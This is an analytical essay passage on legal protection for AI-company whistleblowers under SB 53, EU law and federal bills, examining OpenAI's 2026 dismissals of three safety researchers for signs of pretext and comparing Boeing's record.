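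The list of causes excludes some very large harms. It would not cover a model that taught terrorists to build conventional bombs, however many people they could kill, or a cyberattack that a person directed a model to carry out. The single-incident rule could also exclude a model that threatened hundreds of people in separate accidents.

The Institute for Law & AI worries that staff will stay silent because they can't calculate whether a new kind of risk reaches the threshold. An employee needs only reasonable cause to believe it does, but someone deciding whether to risk a job may not want to depend on how a court interprets that phrase. Reporting a broken promise will often be safer. If a developer's published plan says the company monitors test runs, and it has stopped, an employee can report the breach without estimating how many people might die.

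EU law regulates some of the same dangers directly. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. The whistleblower directive also covers acts that defeat the purpose of EU rules without strictly breaking them. A danger that is lawful in California may therefore be a reportable breach in the EU.

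### The federal bills

Congress has considered protecting AI staff nationwide, but none of the proposals had become law by 8 December 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In March 2026, the bill-tracking site wtfvote.us listed it as still in committee, with no recorded vote.

In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed a nearly identical version of Grassley's bill as an amendment to the defense bill that Congress passes every year, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The paper credits the amendment with adding contractors, though Grassley's original bill already covers independent contractors.

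The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated defense bill on 8 December. Negotiators had worked from the version the committee approved in June and the version the House passed in July, so they would probably have had to add the Grassley–Coons amendment themselves. The committee's announcement doesn't mention the amendment. Even if the negotiated text includes it, the amendment won't protect anyone until the bill becomes law.

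The Great American AI Act is at an earlier stage, as a discussion draft that Representative Jay Obernolte's office dated 2 June 2026. Section 113 would ban retaliation against AI whistleblowers. The draft would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Its effect on Californian staff would depend partly on whether SB 53's protections survived.

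In July, Obernolte and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill drawn from that draft. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the sponsors' summary, which emphasizes audits, transparency and incident reports. The bill may not have kept the whistleblower section, so its text needs checking. According to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026), one member was still pressing in late August for a committee vote in September. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

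#### A lower threshold for danger

Grassley's bill would protect staff who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. SB 53 uses almost the same words but requires the danger to result from a catastrophic risk. The federal bill sets no minimum number of casualties and does not list the ways a model must cause harm. An engineer who reasonably believed that a faulty model could seriously injure 20 people could qualify under the federal standard but not under SB 53's.

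The phrase has a long history in the law protecting federal employees, and Illinois uses a similar test for all workers. Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not required a catastrophe. The federal appeals court that hears many of these cases considers how likely, how soon and how serious the harm would be. A warning about something a future model might do in ten years could still fail that test.

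The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, explains that Grassley's bill covers a failure to respond appropriately to a danger. An employee may therefore need grounds for believing both that the danger exists and that the company handled it badly. AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) recommends deleting the words about the company's response. That would particularly help junior staff, who may see a dangerous test result but not know what executives are doing about it.

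### Disclosures to private groups and the press

The dispute over whom staff may share information with became prominent after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at the Institute for Law & AI, said that California law protects disclosures to the government, to law enforcement or inside the company, but not to private third parties or the press. He knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside AI safety organizations, and said there probably shouldn't be one. He withheld judgment on whether OpenAI was right to dismiss the researchers.

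His institute had already given reasons for limiting who can receive secrets. Rivals might hire staff to obtain the secrets, and a public warning about a dangerous capability might help criminals or foreign governments copy it. A secure government office could receive the same information with less risk.

Advocates of wider protection reply that the government may be unable to do much with the information it receives. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) argues that employees can detect risks far better than regulators, because few people outside the companies understand the technology. Some of the best evidence for this reply comes from Bullock's own institute. It found that California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports from the companies, has no clear power to make them change their behavior. The attorney general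 has no clear mandate to intervene when a company hasn't broken the law, and no federal agency has established authority over these risks.

Outside evaluators at least have the expertise to judge a technical warning. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* calls them the best placed to oversee models because they don't face employees' conflicting incentives. That somewhat overstates their independence, since they often rely on the companies for access. They can't order a company to stop, but they can tell a regulator or the public that a warning is sound.

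The two sides agree on more than the argument over OpenAI suggests. The Institute for Law & AI also wants the law to protect evaluators who report dangers to the government, a protection SB 53 doesn't provide. They disagree about employees who take confidential material to an evaluator without permission. Bullock's position is strongest if a government office can assess a report and act on it in time, and much weaker if the report will sit unread while the company releases the model. Weak regulators are also a reason to hire more experts, but hiring takes too long to help an employee who has a warning now.

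Existing law offers some precedent for a wider rule, because Congress has not always limited protection to disclosures made through official channels. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled for Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to put fewer marshals on flights. The law for government employees protected his disclosure because no statute specifically prohibited it. That law doesn't cover AI company staff.

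The EU directive takes a middle course by protecting people who go public if they first reported to an authority and got no appropriate action within a set time, usually three months. They can go public sooner if they reasonably believe that the danger to the public is imminent, or that the authority would be unlikely to deal with the breach. This addresses the complaint about weak regulators while still requiring most people to try an authority before the press.

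### One disclosure under each law

Suppose an engineer at a large AI developer in San Francisco finds that the software monitoring a model's test runs has missed most of the model's network activity for three weeks. Her manager tells her to leave the problem until after the release. She sends the logs to a private evaluator, and the company fires her for breaching confidentiality.

The aviation statute doesn't cover her employer. Even if she worked for an aircraft maker and had found an equivalent fault there, a report to a private evaluator would not be a report to her employer or the federal government. The statute does protect someone who causes information to reach the government, so she would have a better claim if she had asked the evaluator to pass the logs to the Federal Aviation Administration.

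The nuclear statute doesn't cover an AI company either, but a nuclear engineer in her position would have a somewhat stronger argument, though she couldn't count on winning. That law also protects people who assist in other actions that carry out its purposes, and the Labor Department has sometimes applied such language to staff who contacted journalists or citizens' groups.

SB 53 applies to her employer but does not protect disclosures to the recipient she chose. It would probably have protected her if she had sent the same logs to California's attorney general and reasonably believed that the company had broken a published promise to monitor its tests. Without such a promise, she would need to belong to the covered group and have reason to think that the failure created a catastrophic risk. SB 53 would not protect the evaluator if the company cut off its access for passing on her warning.

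If she worked in Dublin, the monitoring failure might breach the AI Act, and she could report it to the company or a public authority. But she sent the logs to the evaluator, which is neither. The exception for putting information into the public domain may not protect her, because she sent them privately. In some circumstances, she might have had more protection if she had published them.

Grassley's bill would make it easier to show that the danger qualified. But according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative, the bill protects reports to supervisors, regulators and Congress, so it would probably still not cover her disclosure to the evaluator.

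Firing her in San Francisco would therefore probably be legal, but no law would require it. The company could instead warn her, restrict her access for a while and fix the monitoring before the release.

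## Telling retaliation from ordinary discipline

When a company dismisses a dissenter, it nearly always cites a reason other than the dissent, such as a leak, poor performance or a colleague's complaint. Sometimes the company has made the reason up. Cases are harder to judge when the person did break a rule, but the company might have overlooked the breach in someone who had caused less trouble. Lawyers call a stated reason that hides the real one a *pretext*. The methods courts use to detect pretext can also help an outsider judge a company, even when the dissenter has no legal claim.

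### The contributing-factor test

The US aviation and nuclear whistleblower laws, California's general whistleblower law and SB 53 all use the same two-step test. The employee must first show that a protected disclosure was more likely than not a *contributing factor* in the dismissal, meaning that it played some part, even if there were other reasons. The company then loses unless it proves by *clear and convincing evidence* that it would have dismissed the person anyway. That standard is well above "more likely than not" but below the "beyond reasonable doubt" required in a criminal trial. The company bears the heavier burden partly because it holds the emails and personnel files.

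Suppose an engineer emails a confidential file to her personal account a month after objecting to a release, and the company fires her. If it normally gives a written warning for this, her objection probably contributed to the firing, and the company will struggle to prove that it would have fired her anyway. If it fired the last five people who did the same thing, and none of them had objected to anything, it can probably prove that, even if her manager was glad to see her go.

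The employee does not have to prove that anyone meant harm, only that their complaint contributed, even slightly, to the employer's decision. Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the bank UBS, told his supervisor that colleagues on the trading desk were pressing him to slant his reports. UBS dismissed him soon afterward and said it was cutting costs. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Murray did not have to show "retaliatory intent". A year later an appeals court threw out the verdict in his favor because the trial judge had let jurors find for him if his complaint only "tended to affect" the decision.

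When a federal agency says it would have disciplined an employee even without the whistleblowing, the appeals court that hears many federal whistleblower cases considers how strong the evidence of misconduct was, how much motive the officials had to retaliate, and how the agency treated similar employees who were not whistleblowers.

All of this assumes that the employee made a protected disclosure, and sharing information with a private evaluator probably isn't one. A court might therefore never ask why OpenAI dismissed the three researchers. To learn what a company values, a reader can set aside that requirement and ask whether dissent of any kind contributed to the dismissals.

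### Signs of pretext

A dismissal that comes days after a complaint looks suspicious. In 2001 the Supreme Court said that timing alone can establish a link between the two only if the gap is very short, and it cited rulings that three or four months was too long. It also held that a company may go ahead with an action it was considering before the employee complained. The gap should be measured from the day the decision-maker learned of the dissent, which may be long after the employee first spoke up.

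The most useful evidence is usually how the company treated colleagues who broke the same rule but hadn't dissented, especially if they had similar jobs and the same managers. This comparison can still mislead if the company looked harder for breaches by its critics. For example, a company that searches only dissenters' phones will find only dissenters' breaches, so it can punish everyone it catches and still be singling out dissenters.

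A change in the employer's stated reason is another sign of retaliation. The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that jurors who disbelieve an employer's explanation may infer that the employer is covering up discrimination, and courts reason similarly about retaliation. A company that cites "restructuring" on Monday and "a leak" on Friday has contradicted itself, but one that cites "misconduct" on Monday and "a leak" on Friday has only been slow to give details.

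Courts also ask whether the employer skipped its usual steps, such as a warning or a chance to reply. Suspected leaks complicate this, because a company may fear that a warned employee will copy or delete files. The fair comparison is with how it handled other suspected leaks, not lateness or poor work.

### OpenAI's dismissals of autumn 2026

Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni worked on monitorability, how well people can detect what a model is doing or planning by reading its chain of thought. Jasmine Wang co-led the company's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Korbak and Balesni also helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR.

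The Wall Street Journal broke the news of the dismissals and later described the investigation behind them. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarizes the later report, traces the investigation to a September article about Astra. The article described a design that improves the model's performance but makes its reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. Its security team called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher.

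Twenty House Democrats asked about these reports in a letter to Sam Altman. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, they wrote that OpenAI found disappearing messages turned on in the chats with Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Redwood had helped analyze the Hugging Face breach, so the researchers' jobs may have included some contact with its staff, though not necessarily discussing details of Astra's design.

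| 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| July to August | METR and Redwood get six days of access to investigate the Hugging Face breach. METR reports in late August. | Published report; press |
| 1 September | The Information publishes its article about Astra, and a leak inquiry follows. | The article; the inquiry is known from press reports |
| 12 September | Altman promises independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. | Public post |
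| September, exact days unknown | OpenAI's security team asks to see the three's phones and Signal chats. | Press reports |
| About 30 September | OpenAI finds a recording device in an executive meeting room. | Criminal complaint |
| 1 October | News of the dismissals breaks. OpenAI cites mishandled information. | Company statement |
| 7 October | A research leader's memo tells staff that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns. | Memo that OpenAI gave to NPR |
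| 8 October | The three publish their letter and say what reasons they were given. | Letter and posts |
| 9 October | OpenAI repeats its reason and denies that the dismissals were about speaking out. | Company statement |
| 29 October | The House Democrats send 11 sets of questions. | Letter |
| 13 November | Deadline for OpenAI's answers. | Letter |

The lawmakers asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. OpenAI does not appear to have published an answer, though it may have replied privately.

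OpenAI did reply to an earlier letter about security incidents, which Representative Greg Casar and dozens of colleagues sent in August. In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), Casar acknowledges that both companies supplied some information but complains that neither supplied enough. According to the October letter, OpenAI's August reply also left out the two employees' earlier warnings about monitoring. A company may ignore a letter like this on legal advice, since the signers can't compel an answer. OpenAI's silence on the dismissals is therefore weak evidence of a bad motive, but it leaves the central facts unknown.

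#### The security reasons

A company that builds frontier models has good reason to investigate leaks, since rivals and foreign governments would benefit from knowing how Astra works. The press reports differ on what the three supposedly shared. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, while the Wall Street Journal reported that it concerned model designs. These could be two loose descriptions of the same material or two separate allegations.

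OpenAI was also dealing with an apparent spy. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) says that staff found an audio recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI determined that someone had installed it around 28 September. On 9 October, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had joined the company in July 2025. OpenAI also fired him (ABC News, *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug*, 2026). Prosecutors later alleged that he had uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential documents, and that he had ties to the Saudi government (Moon, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, 2026).

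The bug cannot have prompted the leak inquiry, which followed an article published four weeks before anyone installed the device. It probably didn't prompt the phone inspections either, unless they took place on the last day of September. Alfozan's arrest came eight days after the news of the dismissals, although some coverage suggests it came before the dismissals. Executives found the bug about a day before the dismissals became public, and the discovery could have made them less willing to tolerate any breach. OpenAI has not publicly linked the bug to the dismissals, and nobody has accused the three researchers of involvement.

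#### Whether OpenAI's reasons changed

OpenAI has given a fairly consistent public reason for dismissing the three researchers. On 1 October it told CBS News that they had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" and that it had found a pattern of misconduct (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). Eight days later it said they had violated "clear policies" on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It also denied that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

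The public and private reasons are less consistent. Korbak says the only reason the company gave him was how he communicated with METR. But OpenAI told NPR that the mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluation group and that all three had broken its policies more than once. It also did not link the dismissals to METR in its comments to Forlini (2026) for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. The broader allegation may concern only Wang and Balesni, or Korbak's manager may have summarized the case badly. If OpenAI added to its reasons for dismissing Korbak only after he complained in public, that would be a sign of pretext.

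A single statement about three people makes this difficult to test. The three describe different conduct, so OpenAI may have a good case against one and a poor case against another.

#### Tomek Korbak

Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and said the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He says nobody told him which of his statements to METR were wrong or when he had made them, and that the company put nothing in writing. Companies often escort people out after a security dismissal, so the guard is weak evidence of retaliation. The missing details matter more, because an employee can't rebut an allegation that nobody has described to him.

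The alleged offense was also part of his job. Korbak and colleagues say in their letter that the investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was writing its internal policies as the work went on, and that Korbak tried to follow the policies as they stood. If so, it is hard to see how he could have broken a "clear" policy on dealing with METR. He could still have done something that was forbidden even without a special policy, such as sending METR details of a product unrelated to the breach.

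The usual test for retaliation is to consider what would have happened without the dissent. That is hard to do here because Korbak's contact with METR was both the suspected breach and part of his safety work, so one can't be removed without the other. A better test is to compare him with a hypothetical engineer who shared equally sensitive information with a chip supplier while working on a joint project. If OpenAI would have dismissed that engineer too, its account is plausible. If it would only have reminded the engineer of the rules, Korbak's dealings with a safety evaluator probably explain his harsher treatment.

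METR presumably has its own record of what Korbak told it, but declined to comment to NPR. On the public evidence, his dismissal is hard to accept as ordinary discipline, mainly because the only reason he reports for it is a vague complaint about work the company had assigned him.

#### Jasmine Wang

Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. According to the letter, the company had given her access for recruiting. She asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it, but IT did not, and the executive's messages kept appearing in her inbox alongside her own. When she clicked on a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

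If that is the full story, dismissal was far out of proportion, which is a reason to look for another motive. But OpenAI's statement that each of the three broke its policies more than once may mean that she opened other messages. Computer records could settle most of this, since mail logs usually show which messages someone opened and when, and the IT department should have her requests. The executive can also say whether she reported the mistake.

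Her link to dissent is less direct than Korbak's. She coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up, and the letter says 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition that popularized it. OpenAI is not known to have dismissed the other signers, which is evidence that it didn't punish people simply for supporting a slowdown. It could still have held a grudge against her for coining the term, and an unusually prominent critic may have no similar colleague to be compared with.

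#### Mikita Balesni

Balesni was trying to get AI companies to agree to limits on models whose reasoning people can't monitor. That required him to discuss technical matters with outsiders, including people at rival companies. He wrote that OpenAI accused him in his exit call of "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies doing.

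His work and the suspected leak both concerned designs that make a model's reasoning less visible. This overlap gave the security team a reason to question him. It also gave OpenAI a possible motive to silence him, because it was embarrassing that Astra, a flagship product, was harder to monitor. The three reply that they had no reason to leak the Astra story, because the article undermined their efforts to reach an agreement between companies.

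Whether Balesni broke a rule depends heavily on what senior people had approved. The letter says he discussed his work with board members and top executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. If the executives knew what he was sending, the company punished him for something it had allowed. They may instead have supported the project in general without seeing the documents or knowing about the Signal chats. The letter also mentions rumors about a "board-level memo" that someone had shared. The three say OpenAI never raised this with them, so they had no chance to answer it.

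Using disappearing messages is also weak evidence of leaking, because someone worried about a stolen phone would want them too. But when staff use them for work, it is difficult to check later what they shared. OpenAI also had a legitimate reason to want complete records, since it faced several official inquiries by the end of September.

### The records that would separate the explanations

OpenAI holds most of the evidence that could resolve the dispute, though METR, Greenblatt and the three researchers may hold some of it.

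| Question | Supports ordinary discipline | Supports retaliation | Who knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did Korbak tell METR? | Secrets unrelated to the investigation, after an instruction to keep them private | Information METR needed, with his managers' knowledge | OpenAI, METR, Korbak |
| What did Wang open? | Several of the executive's emails, without reporting it | One email, which she reported within minutes | OpenAI's mail and IT records, the executive, Wang |
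| What had executives allowed Balesni to share? | General discussion only | The documents he actually sent | Executives, board members, his managers, Balesni |
| What was in the Signal chats? | Design details that Greenblatt was not entitled to see | Published facts, or matters within Redwood's assignment | The participants, as far as messages survive; OpenAI's security team |
| Whose phones did OpenAI ask to inspect? | Those of everyone likely to know about the suspected leak | Mainly those of safety staff who had criticized the company | OpenAI |
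| What happened to other staff who broke the same rules? | OpenAI dismissed them too | It warned them or did nothing | OpenAI |

The last two questions matter most, because they apply to all three people and do not depend on anyone's memory of a conversation. OpenAI could answer them without revealing technical secrets. For example, it could report that it had asked 40 people to show their phones and had dismissed six others for similar breaches in the past two years. Numbers like these would make its account much more credible.

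The timing of the dismissals doesn't show whether they were retaliation or ordinary discipline. They came about five weeks after METR's report and one month after the article about Astra, so they fit a reaction to the safety investigation about as well as they fit a leak inquiry. Koch and two co-authors argue that OpenAI promised to share information with outside evaluators and then reportedly fired people for doing so. That coincidence doesn't prove much either, because a company can promise evaluators access and still want to control which employee gives it and what they hand over.

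The public evidence is enough to doubt OpenAI's account, but not to reject it. The researchers' closeness to outside safety groups plausibly contributed to their dismissal, since two of them say the company told them it did. Nobody outside OpenAI can yet tell whether it would have dismissed less troublesome employees for the same conduct.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI had already fired a member of a safety team, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. Woo and Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, reported that the company had fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, and that it was unclear what either had leaked.

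Aschenbrenner had written a memo warning that OpenAI was not doing enough to stop foreign governments, especially China's, from stealing its secrets, and he shared it with the board after a security breach. In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger thezvi retells Aschenbrenner's account from a later interview. Aschenbrenner said the official reason for his dismissal was a brainstorming document, which he considered harmless, that he had shared with three outside researchers about six months earlier. He also said the company told him it was firing him instead of giving him a warning because of the security memo.

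If Aschenbrenner remembers the conversation correctly, the memo clearly contributed to his dismissal. The remark would also undermine the defense that OpenAI would have dismissed him anyway, because it implies that the leak alone deserved only a warning. But he is the only known source for the remark, and OpenAI told The New York Times that the dismissal had nothing to do with the memo (Fortune, 2024).

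Izmailov's case would be a useful comparison if more were known about it. He worked on reasoning, though he had also spent time on the safety team, and he is not known to have sent the board a similar memo. If he and Aschenbrenner had shared comparable documents, his dismissal would suggest that OpenAI treated leakers alike. Politics could also explain Aschenbrenner's dismissal. He was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Altman the previous November. Executives could have wanted an opponent gone without caring much about the leak or the memo.

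The memo is a problem for OpenAI even on the company's own account. In it, Aschenbrenner argued for guarding secrets more closely, and he gave it to the board, which oversees the executives, so an executive who objected to his sharing it could hardly have been worried about secrecy.

### Ryan Beiermeister

In 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy, after she opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. OpenAI said she had sexually discriminated against a male coworker, which she called "absolutely false", according to a report by the radio station KFGO that cited The Wall Street Journal and did not name her.

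Her opposition to the plan and the complaint against her could both be genuine. A company must take a discrimination complaint seriously whatever the accused person thinks of its products. It may have a legal duty to stop the discrimination, though not necessarily by dismissing someone. It also has to protect the coworker's privacy, which is a good reason to say little.

The date of the complaint would be especially useful. If the coworker complained before Beiermeister opposed the plan, retaliation is less likely, although managers could still have punished her more harshly because of her opposition. It would also help to know whether anyone who wanted the product released had a say in the investigation or the penalty, and what OpenAI had done in similar discrimination cases. None of this is public. Her case deserves less weight than the others as evidence about safety, because outsiders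 know little beyond an accusation and a denial.

### Why secrecy and concealment look alike

Suppose one AI company has a valuable design and no unusual safety problem, while another has discovered that its design is dangerous and wants to hide this. If an article described its design, either company would investigate, want to know which employees had been talking to outsiders, and refuse to say publicly what those employees had shared. Lawyers might also advise both companies to say as little as possible about dismissals and put little in writing, since an employee could use a written reason in a lawsuit.

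In OpenAI's case, the same information may be both a trade secret and a safety concern. A design that makes Astra perform better is worth hiding from rivals, but if it also makes the model's reasoning harder to monitor, safety researchers have good reason to discuss it with outside experts. An executive who stops that discussion protects the company's advantage and keeps people from learning about the risk, whatever the executive's motive. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) describes the three researchers as fighting to keep AI systems' workings visible and to let outsiders examine them.

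If someone trustworthy offers to examine the evidence in private and promises confidentiality, the company protecting only a trade secret loses little by agreeing, while the company hiding retaliation risks exposure. Agreeing to such a review is therefore good evidence that a company has nothing to hide about the dismissal. Refusing doesn't prove concealment, since an honest company may object to the cost or the precedent.

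### What a credible process would involve

Clear rules have to come before the investigation. Employees who work with outside evaluators need to know whom they may talk to, what they may share, which messaging apps they may use and who can approve an exception. The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with external safety organizations, and the company said it agreed with their recommendations. Such rules could be stricter than the informal practice they replace, which would be a loss for safety work, but employees could at least see the limits and argue about them.

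The company should then give the accused person written reasons that state the rule, the conduct and the date, and let them answer before it decides. The document can stay confidential. A company that fears further leaks can suspend the person's access in the meantime. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1996 policy statement suggests a similar "holding period" for employees who say they have suffered retaliation, during which the employer maintains or restores their pay and benefits until the dispute is resolved.

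Someone other than the managers the dissenter criticized should review the disciplinary decision. Some US nuclear operators send proposed dismissals to a review board of senior executives. Before the company acts, the board checks whether the punishment is connected to a safety concern and whether colleagues are likely to see it as a reprisal. But executives are not fully independent, and neither is a law firm that depends on the company for work. A committee of the company's board of directors could instead appoint a retired judge and provide access to the personnel files of other employees who broke the same rules. The reviewer needs the power to recommend reinstatement and should publish at least a short conclusion.

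In its public statement of 9 October, OpenAI called its investigation "thorough". It has not said who carried it out, whether anybody independent checked the result, or whether Korbak, Wang and Balesni could respond to the evidence before the company dismissed them. The three addressed their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two advisory bodies. They did not ask for their jobs back. Any of the three bodies could still ask for an independent review, and most of the records it would need should still exist, except for any Signal messages that have disappeared.

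## Judging a record of many cases: Boeing

A single vindictive manager can explain why one dissenter was punished, but not why a series of them were punished in different factories over many years. Boeing is one of the best-documented companies in which to look for such a pattern. Investigators, reporters and Congress questioned its staff and obtained internal documents after 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, and again after a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off another MAX in flight in January 2024.

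Complaints are stronger evidence when they are independent of one another. Ten complaints from one building may all concern the same manager, and people who have read about a famous whistleblower may describe their own troubles in the same terms. Documents written before the publicity help rule out that influence.

### The best-known cases

The table covers five Boeing employees and Joshua Dean, who worked for Spirit AeroSystems, the maker of the 737's fuselage. Spirit was a separate company until Boeing bought it in December 2025, so Dean's dismissal was Spirit's decision. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates US aviation, and Speak Up is Boeing's internal reporting system.

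| Person | Concern | Channel | What the company did about the hazard | What happened to the person | Official finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Barnett, 787 quality manager, 2012–2017 | Lost defective parts, metal slivers, faulty oxygen bottles, missing inspections | Managers and the ethics office, then OSHA and the FAA | Corrected its parts tracking after the FAA stepped in; says the issues he raised did not affect safety | Low ratings, reassignment, failed transfer requests; retired early | FAA upheld the complaint about parts; no final ruling on retaliation |
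| Ed Pierson, senior manager at the 737 factory, 2018 | Exhausted workers and schedule pressure | Head of the 737 program, then the chief executive, the board and Congress | Kept production going | Retired in August 2018; no known reprisal | None known on his warning |
| Curtis Ewbank, 737 MAX engineer, 2019 | Managers' rejection of a backup check on airspeed readings, partly over cost | Internal ethics complaint after the crashes, then Congress | Later agreed with regulators to add a related check on the MAX's sensors | Wrote that he feared retaliation; no known reprisal | None known on his complaint |
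| Joshua Dean, Spirit quality auditor, 2022 | Misdrilled holes in a 737 MAX pressure bulkhead | Managers, then the FAA and the Labor Department | Spirit disclosed the defect in August 2023 | Spirit dismissed him in April 2023 over a different defect he had missed; he died of an infection in 2024 | FAA told him an approved safety program had handled his concerns; no known ruling on the dismissal |
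| Sam Mohawk, 737 quality investigator, 2023 | Lost defective parts; orders to delete records of them | Speak Up, then OSHA and the Senate | No action for months, by his account | Still in his job when he complained to OSHA in June 2024 | None known on his complaint |
| Sam Salehpour, 787 engineer, 2024 | Gaps between fuselage panels | Supervisors, then the FAA and the Senate | Had paused deliveries over gaps; disputes some of his claims | Moved to the 777 | FAA reportedly opened an investigation |

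The complaints at Boeing itself are mostly about transfers, ratings and exclusion. Salehpour told a Senate subcommittee that his supervisor stopped inviting him to meetings and that he was then offered a "new job" on another aircraft. "They do it pretty stealthily," he said, according to Fortune (2024). A count of dismissals would miss this treatment, as it would miss what Thiokol did to Boisjoly and McDonald. But large manufacturers also move engineers between programs for ordinary reasons, so a transfer is weaker evidence of retaliation than a firing.

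Pierson's case would also look harmless if we only counted punishments. In June 2018, four months before the first crash, he emailed the head of the 737 program to recommend halting production. He wrote that schedule pressure was leading workers to bypass established processes, deliberately or not. He added that for the first time in his life he was hesitant about letting his family board a Boeing plane, according to the BBC's *Boeing whistleblower raises doubts over 787 oxygen system*, which quotes the email without naming him. Boeing did not halt production. Whether the factory's problems contributed to the crashes is disputed. Ethiopian investigators blamed a production-related electrical fault for the sensor failure in the second crash, while US investigators thought a bird strike was more likely.

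The strongest pattern across factories concerns defective parts. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Preliminary Information from the Subcommittee's Inquiry into Boeing's Safety and Quality Practices* (2024) sets out similar allegations by Mohawk at the Renton plant and Merle Meyers at Everett, both in Washington state, and by Barnett at North Charleston, South Carolina. Meyers, a quality manager who left in 2023 after 30 years, said production staff took scrapped parts back for use on aircraft. He gave the subcommittee improvised release forms, some dating back to 2002. According to one from 2015, replacements cost $41,000 each and took 18 months to arrive.

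Majority-party staff wrote the memo, which mostly reports allegations then untested in court. But the old forms predate the 2024 publicity, so it can't have prompted them, and FAA auditors found weak control of scrap parts when they inspected 737 production that winter. The record is therefore stronger evidence of a company-wide problem with parts than of a company-wide practice of punishing people who reported such a problem.

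### John Barnett's warnings

Barnett had worked for Boeing for more than 20 years when he moved from Everett to the new 787 plant in North Charleston in 2010. As a quality manager, he had to ensure that inspectors checked the work and recorded every defect. His account of what followed comes mainly from his *First Amended Complaint*, which his lawyers filed in May 2021, and from about 12 hours of testimony in March 2024.

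One of his earliest objections was to a program that let mechanics approve their own work. The FAA later raised similar objections. In November 2017 it told Boeing that replacing physical inspections with checks of data was "not acceptable", and it sent another critical letter in 2021. By late 2022 Boeing had stopped letting Charleston mechanics inspect their own work, although an anonymous whistleblower told the Senate subcommittee that mechanics could still approve each other's work.

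The FAA confirmed more of Barnett's complaint about lost parts. He said managers had told him to close the records of missing defective parts without finding the parts, and that he refused. He complained to the FAA on 19 January 2017. By March, Boeing had reviewed 45 records and identified 53 lost parts, with 176 records still to check. The FAA concluded that staff had not followed the approved process for tracking such parts, and ordered Boeing to take remedial action. Boeing told the BBC it had since resolved the findings. The FAA did not confirm Barnett's suspicion that someone had installed the missing parts on aircraft.

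Barnett complained that 75 of 300 oxygen bottles had failed to discharge in a test, and that managers had removed him from the investigation. The FAA could not substantiate his claim that Boeing had done nothing, because Boeing said it was working on the problem. Boeing later acknowledged that it had found some faulty bottles in 2017, and said it had kept them off its planes. This acknowledgment confirms that some bottles were defective, as Barnett said, but not his 25 percent failure rate or his claim that Boeing had done nothing.

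Barnett had also reported that fasteners were shedding titanium slivers up to three inches long above electrical equipment. Tully (2024), in *The Boeing whistleblower testified for 12 hours before his suicide*, reports that FAA audits found slivers in all ten planes inspected. Boeing decided the slivers were not a safety threat but changed its process to keep them out of new aircraft. Barnett had wanted workers to open up the affected planes and clean them, but he said a manager rejected this as too expensive.

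### The retaliation claim

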